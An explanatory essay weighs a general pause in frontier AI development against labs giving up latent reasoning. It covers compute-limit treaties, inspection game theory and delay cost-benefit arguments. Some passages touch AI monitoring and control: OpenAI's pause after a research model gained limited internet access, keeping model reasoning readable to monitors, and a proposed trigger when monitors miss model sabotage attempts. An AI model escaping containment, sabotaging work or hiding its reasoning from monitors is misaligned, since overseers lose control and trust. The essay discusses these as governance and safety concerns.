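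The companies' own proposals are milder. In June 2026, Anthropic called for a pause, provided that "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" stopped on the same terms. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* that in February the company had dropped its promise to train a model only if it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said at the time that stopping unilaterally "wouldn't actually help anyone".

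"Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 statement by employees of frontier AI companies, asked only for the technical and political tools to slow down later. Peter Wildeford, who had talked to many of the signatories, said "they don't want a pause" in Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026).

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligence and any system with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. It has not become law. In November, Casar said that a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement was a priority for the next Congress. The narrower ban would require every developer to give up one research direction,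 though that direction is the hardest to define and check.

### OpenAI's short pauses

OpenAI has halted some of its own work twice. On August 18, 2026, it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (2026). A research model later gained limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. According to *Managing frontier AI risk*, which the company published in November, frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

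OpenAI didn't need its rivals to agree to either pause, and a company loses little of its lead in eleven days. The September pause also had a clear end, because engineers could fix the containment problem. Nobody knows how to make a much more capable model reliably safe in eleven days, so these pauses are weak evidence about whether a company would stop for a year.

The September pause led OpenAI to give up live internet access during frontier training, a lasting restriction on one method. The recombinant DNA moratorium ended similarly, with rules that let most work resume but still prohibited a few experiments.

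### The main differences

| | Giving up one method | General pause |
|---|---|---|
| What stops | One design or training practice | Frontier training, and in some versions research too |
| Cost | The method's advantage over the next-best one | Most of the benefits of better models while the pause lasts |
| Time gained | Little for AI as a whole, perhaps years for readable reasoning | About as long as the pause, if nobody cheats |
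| Effect of other methods | They replace the one given up | They can undermine the pause |
| Checking | Someone has to see designs or training records | Inspectors can find large data centres, but not new ideas |
| Ending it | Reviewers judge one method | Reviewers judge whether more capable AI is safe |
| Catch-up afterwards | Mostly limited to that method | Possibly very fast, with more chips and better algorithms |

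Giving up one research direction gains much less time than a general pause. Suppose a method makes development 5% faster. Work that takes 24 months with the method would take about 25 without it, so giving it up would delay AI progress by about five weeks, compared with about a year for a one-year pause. A developer that gives up latent reasoning should therefore expect to gain little time. The main benefit is that monitors can keep reading its models' reasoning for longer.

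The two also differ in whether switching to other methods is desirable. People who want a company to give up latent reasoning hope it will switch to methods that leave readable text. During a general pause, switching methods is a way around the rules. For example, a company that can't do large training runs could have its researchers work on getting more out of small ones.

A company that gives up one research direction can still make progress in many other ways. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using the public data and model recipes of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over that period, while better recipes, which include architecture, made it 3.7 times as efficient. The models were tiny by frontier standards, but if the pattern holds for large ones, a company that gave up a promising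 architecture would still have better data, the bigger source of progress.

### Why pauses usually limit computing power

Computing power is the easiest part of AI development to count. Carlsmith points out that the most advanced chips depend on a few companies, such as ASML and TSMC, and that frontier companies run them in large data centres that need a lot of electricity. A researcher with a new idea about training needs none of this until they test it on a large scale.

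The draft treaty would have governments find existing AI chips, track new ones and inspect them. Outside monitored sites, nobody could keep more computing power than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip does about 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them would take roughly four years to reach the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations, so a secret project on that scale would be very slow.

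Better algorithms weaken this kind of limit. Carlsmith uses a 2024 estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If a leading developer stops and a rival with a fraction *f* of its computing power keeps improving its algorithms at that rate, the rival catches up after about

8 × log₂(1/*f*) months.

A rival with a tenth of the computing power would need about 27 months, and one with a hundredth would need about 53. If AI systems doubled the speed of algorithmic research, these times would halve. Progress might also slow during a pause because researchers would have less computing power for experiments.

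In December 2026, Kaplan wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithms had contributed more than anything else to recent growth in capability. He reported that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that outsiders had usually overestimated the number.

In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) thought Kaplan's statement was bad news for a pause. *Plan A* would make algorithmic research public, on the assumption that inspectors were watching every cluster large enough to use it dangerously. backslashN worried that unmonitored clusters might soon be that large, or might be already. Someone replied that Kaplan's statement covered most, but not all, of the year's models, so the strongest ones could still have used more computing power.

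A run of 10²⁶ operations would still take 10,000 H100 chips about seven and a half months. That many chips would be hard to hide in an ordinary office, but many more companies and governments could manage such a run than one ten times as large. Limits on computing power can therefore still work, but inspectors would have to watch smaller clusters, and the limits would have to fall as algorithms improved. Kaplan still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

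### Why the draft treaty restricts research too

At the rate Carlsmith uses, after about four and a half years a training run at the treaty's limit could match one of today's 10²⁶-operation models. The treaty would therefore restrict research that brings superintelligence closer. It would also restrict research that makes cheating harder to detect, which might include ways to train a large model across many small, scattered clusters.

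Scher and colleagues want these restrictions to be narrow and enforced partly through interviews and whistleblowers. Drafting them would raise the same problems as drafting a promise about latent reasoning, but across many more methods. The drafters would have to define the forbidden work, and inspectors would have to check for it without relying on the size of a data centre. Carlsmith thinks countries could do this fairly well within their own borders, but he fears the surveillance they would need to be confident that no one anywhere was doing secret research.

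Even a slowdown that only limits computing power needs a definition of forbidden work. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log how they use their chips and move some of them from capability research to other work, such as serving customers. In one example, capability research falls from 66% to 20% of a company's computing power. If research speed grows with the square root of computing power, as in one model of the AI race, the research would slow to about 55% of its former speed.

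A company could try to evade such a limit by calling its capability research something else. Westover and Sheffield (2026) would rather count some harmless work as capability research than let real capability research escape the limit (*How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*). Basic logs wouldn't be reliable enough if companies tried to cheat, but Dean and Larsen think extra auditing could keep the error to about 6%. Anthropic has started to publish how it divides its computing power and plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

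### How long an agreement could last

An agreement might become harder to keep over time, even if inspectors could count every chip. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries, one six months ahead of the other. If the leader stopped and the follower kept going, the follower would need about 12 months to catch up, rather than six, because it learns much of what it knows from the leader and has less left to copy as it gets closer.

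The leader therefore has up to 12 months to notice cheating and restart its own programme. But in the model, both countries keep adding chips during the pause, and their computing power doubles every six months. A secret programme that starts later has more computing power, so it catches up faster even though the starting gap in capability is the same.

| Months into the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up |
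|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months |
| 12 | 8.6 months |
| 18 | 7.1 months |
| 24 | 5.7 months |

To see when cooperation breaks down, Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the agreement, 1.0 if they race, and 3.2 if it cheats without getting caught in time. A cheater who does get caught ends up in the race. Cheating stops being attractive when the chance of getting caught, *P*, satisfies

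1.0 × *P* + 3.2 × (1 − *P*) ≤ 2.5,

so *P* has to be at least 32%. If inspectors detect cheating at a rate of *m* per month and have *w* months to do it, *P* is 1 − exp(−*mw*), and *mw* has to be at least 0.383.

Inspections also lower each country's payoff by 27*m*, where *m* is the monthly inspection rate. Before subtracting this, cooperation gives each country 1.5 more than racing, so neither will accept a rate above 1.5 / 27, or about 0.056 a month. At that rate, inspectors need about 6.9 months to deter cheating. The follower's catch-up time drops below this after 18.9 months of the pause, and from then on both countries prefer racing to accepting enough inspections to deter cheating.

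Halving the cost of inspections would keep the agreement workable until month 31.8, while doubling it would rule out an agreement from the start. If both countries also agreed to do the same amount of safety research, and inspectors could verify it, cooperation would be worth more and could last until month 25.5. An agreement between countries of similar strength would be more fragile. A country six months behind the leader but with equal computing power would catch up in 4.4 months.

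Gan chose the payoffs and costs for illustration, so these dates aren't forecasts. The model also treats it as a serious loss if the follower overtakes the leader even briefly, although the leader could still reach the most advanced AI first after restarting. At the minimum level of inspection, a country that cheated would still get away with it 68% of the time, so real governments would probably want more inspection.

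The point about growing computing power doesn't depend on the exact payoffs, though. If computing power doubles every six months, it grows 16-fold during a two-year pause. If research speed rises with the square root of computing power, research would resume at four times its old pace. Limiting the production of new chips would reduce that jump and give inspectors more time.

A country gains much less by cheating on a promise to give up one method than by cheating on a general pause. Its rival is still developing AI by every other method, so the cheater gains only the advantage of the forbidden one. The rival would have more time to respond but would also find the cheating harder to notice.

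### When a delay is worth it

Even a perfectly enforced pause has a cost, because people keep dying from causes that a safe superintelligence might prevent. Carlsmith compares this cost with the benefit of extra time for safety research. Suppose the chance that superintelligence causes a catastrophe is *p* if it arrives now, and a year's delay would cut this by Δ. Meanwhile there is a chance *b* each year of dying from something else. In a simple model that counts only the chance of reaching a safe superintelligence, waiting a year is better if

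(1 − *b*)(1 − *p* + Δ) > 1 − *p*.

About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, so *b* is 0.75% for the average individual. For civilisation, Carlsmith uses a 0.1% annual chance of some other catastrophe that ends humanity's prospects. With *p* at 20%, a year's delay would have to cut the risk from AI by about 0.6 percentage points to benefit the average individual, and by 0.08 points to benefit civilisation. He puts the required cut at roughly 0.1 to 1 point for each year of delay and thinks safety research could easily achieve this, at least for a few years.

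The calculation also shows when to stop waiting. If the risk started at 20% and fell by a tenth of its value each year, the average person would want to wait about ten years. By then the risk would be about 7%, and another year of waiting would reduce it too little to be worth the deaths. Someone concerned only with civilisation's survival would wait about 29 years. Carlsmith therefore disagrees with advocates who would continue a pause until the remaining risk was almost zero.

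Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes the case for much shorter delays. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they might live another 1,400 years. Launching it immediately, rather than never, would then raise life expectancy as long as the chance of killing everyone was below

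1 − 40 / 1,400 ≈ 97%.

This argument applies only to a permanent ban, because it leaves out the option of waiting for a safer launch. When Bostrom includes that option, the best delay is usually no more than a few years, unless the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow. He expects safety research to progress fastest just after developers have built a system that could become superintelligent, because researchers could then test the system itself. Under many of his assumptions, the best plan is to build such a system quickly, then pause for a few months or years before using it fully.

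Much of the disagreement is about whose interests to count. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers only people alive today, and the old and the sick among them have the most to lose from waiting. He says in a note with the online version that other factors would matter to an overall judgment. Carlsmith thinks leaving out future generations would be a glaring moral omission. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58 and thinks AI might kill him before he turns 65, regards the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

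They also disagree about the death rate. Bostrom takes 40 remaining years of life to mean a 2.5% annual risk of death, which Carlsmith thinks is too high. With 2.5% in the simple model, the person who wanted to wait ten years would instead want to launch at once. The lower figure seems better for a delay of a few years, because it is close to the rate at which people would die during that time. Over several decades, their death rate would rise as they aged.

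On both accounts, giving up a single method is easier to justify than a general pause. If giving up latent reasoning delayed superintelligence by two months, the delay would do about a sixth as much harm as a year's pause. To be justified, it would need to reduce the risk from AI by only about 0.01 to 0.1 percentage points. A reduction of that size seems plausible if readable reasoning helps developers catch even a few serious problems, though nobody has measured the effect.

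### Objections to giving up only one method

People who favour a pause can object that giving up one research direction doesn't address the main problem. Models would keep getting more capable, and ordinary improvements in pretraining are already making them harder to monitor. A company could keep a promise to avoid latent reasoning and still build a model that nobody could control. The promise would also do little to prevent mass unemployment or to stop a small group from using AI to seize power.

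Carlsmith argues that anyone who opposes restraint but accepts that humanity might need a long delay to survive should have some plan for that case. The same challenge applies to proposals to give up one method, since doing so would not provide a long delay.

A company could also advertise its narrow promise to give up an unsafe method while it moves quickly on everything else, and legislators might conclude that the industry is dealing with the problem. This is more likely if the company gives up something it didn't want anyway.

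But companies can use calls for a pause as cover too. Anthropic made its call about a week after filing confidentially to sell shares to the public, and some observers suspected hype, as Nolan reported. The White House adviser David Sacks had earlier accused the company of using safety to slow its rivals, which it denies. Whatever Anthropic's motives, a company that promises to give up a valuable method loses something immediately, whereas one that calls for everyone to stop together loses nothing until the others agree. Outsiders can also at least ask for evidence that a company is keeping its promise to give up a method.

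### Objections to a general pause

Many people doubt that a pause could happen. Scher and colleagues accept that there isn't enough political will for their treaty today. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but didn't enforce the pause elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

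Roussel and colleagues are more hopeful. In their model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and a pause can be in both countries' interest if they think losing control would be bad enough compared with the benefits of winning. But the incentive to race is strongest when the countries are nearly equal, and Roussel and colleagues think the conditions for a pause currently look limited. Political will can change, however, and they cite a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe and controllable.

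A pause could also concentrate power. This may be manageable within one country, because a regulator can approve AI models without building any, just as aviation regulators don't build aircraft. Carlsmith sees no equally neutral body to do this between countries. China and the United States would each fear that evaluators might pass its secrets to the other. To avoid this, countries might merge their work into one huge project, or a single country might use military force to stop the rest. Either could leave a few people with enormous power. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty carries some authoritarian risk but think the present path carries more.

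Stopping all AI work would also stop some safety research. Carlsmith thinks a pause should allow research on making real AI systems safe, including research done by AI systems themselves. That research needs computing power. Some advocates would instead use the time to create more intelligent humans who could solve the safety problem. Carlsmith expects that to take more than a decade if it relies on changing biological brains, which is probably longer than an international pause could last.

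Bostrom lists other ways a pause could go wrong. If it came too early and nothing bad happened, people might refuse to pause again when it mattered. An exemption for national security could move research from companies to the military, where fewer outsiders would see it. A temporary pause could also become a permanent ban. Giving up one method carries some of these risks in milder form. For example, work on latent reasoning could move to less careful developers, but most AI research would stay where it is.

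### Combining the two

Developers could give up latent reasoning now while governments prepare for a pause they may need later. Both depend on outsiders being able to learn what happens inside AI companies. An evaluator already at a company to check a model's depth could also check how the company uses its chips. If companies can't keep or verify a promise about one design, that would be a warning before anyone relies on them to keep a promise to pause, which would require them to give up much more.

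Giving up some research directions would also make a later pause last longer. If developers kept AI systems from running AI research, algorithms would probably improve more slowly. In the earlier calculation, a rival with a hundredth of the leader's computing power would need 53 months to catch up if algorithms improved at the ordinary rate, but only 27 if automation doubled that rate. A ban on self-improvement like the one Casar wants could therefore strengthen a limit on computing power.

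A pause could also take effect only when monitoring fell behind. In November 2026, Pachocki proposed that developers agree on shared limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not exceed them until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Unlike a ban on latent reasoning, these limits would cover ordinary improvements in pretraining.

Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own figures, but he thinks limits on pretraining loss, which is closely related to perplexity, have drawbacks. One is that pretraining loss doesn't include what a model learns from reinforcement learning. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think a simple perplexity limit would be good but worse than other ways of slowing development, partly because companies could game it. For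 example, they suggest that a model that never used the letter Z could be extremely capable, though it would presumably be bad at predicting ordinary text.

A combined agreement could use several measures to make this harder. In a hypothetical example, developers might give up designs above a certain opaque serial depth and test every new model for what it can do without written reasoning. If a model could solve problems that would take a student an hour, and monitors missed more than 5% of its attempts at sabotage, all the developers would stop training more capable models until monitoring improved. They could still do safety research and serve customers.

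The ban on particular designs should probably outlast the pause. Companies would restart with more chips and better algorithms, so their models might improve unusually fast, and it would be especially important that people could read those models' reasoning. Developers could resume ordinary training first, test their new monitors on the resulting models, and only then start using latent reasoning.
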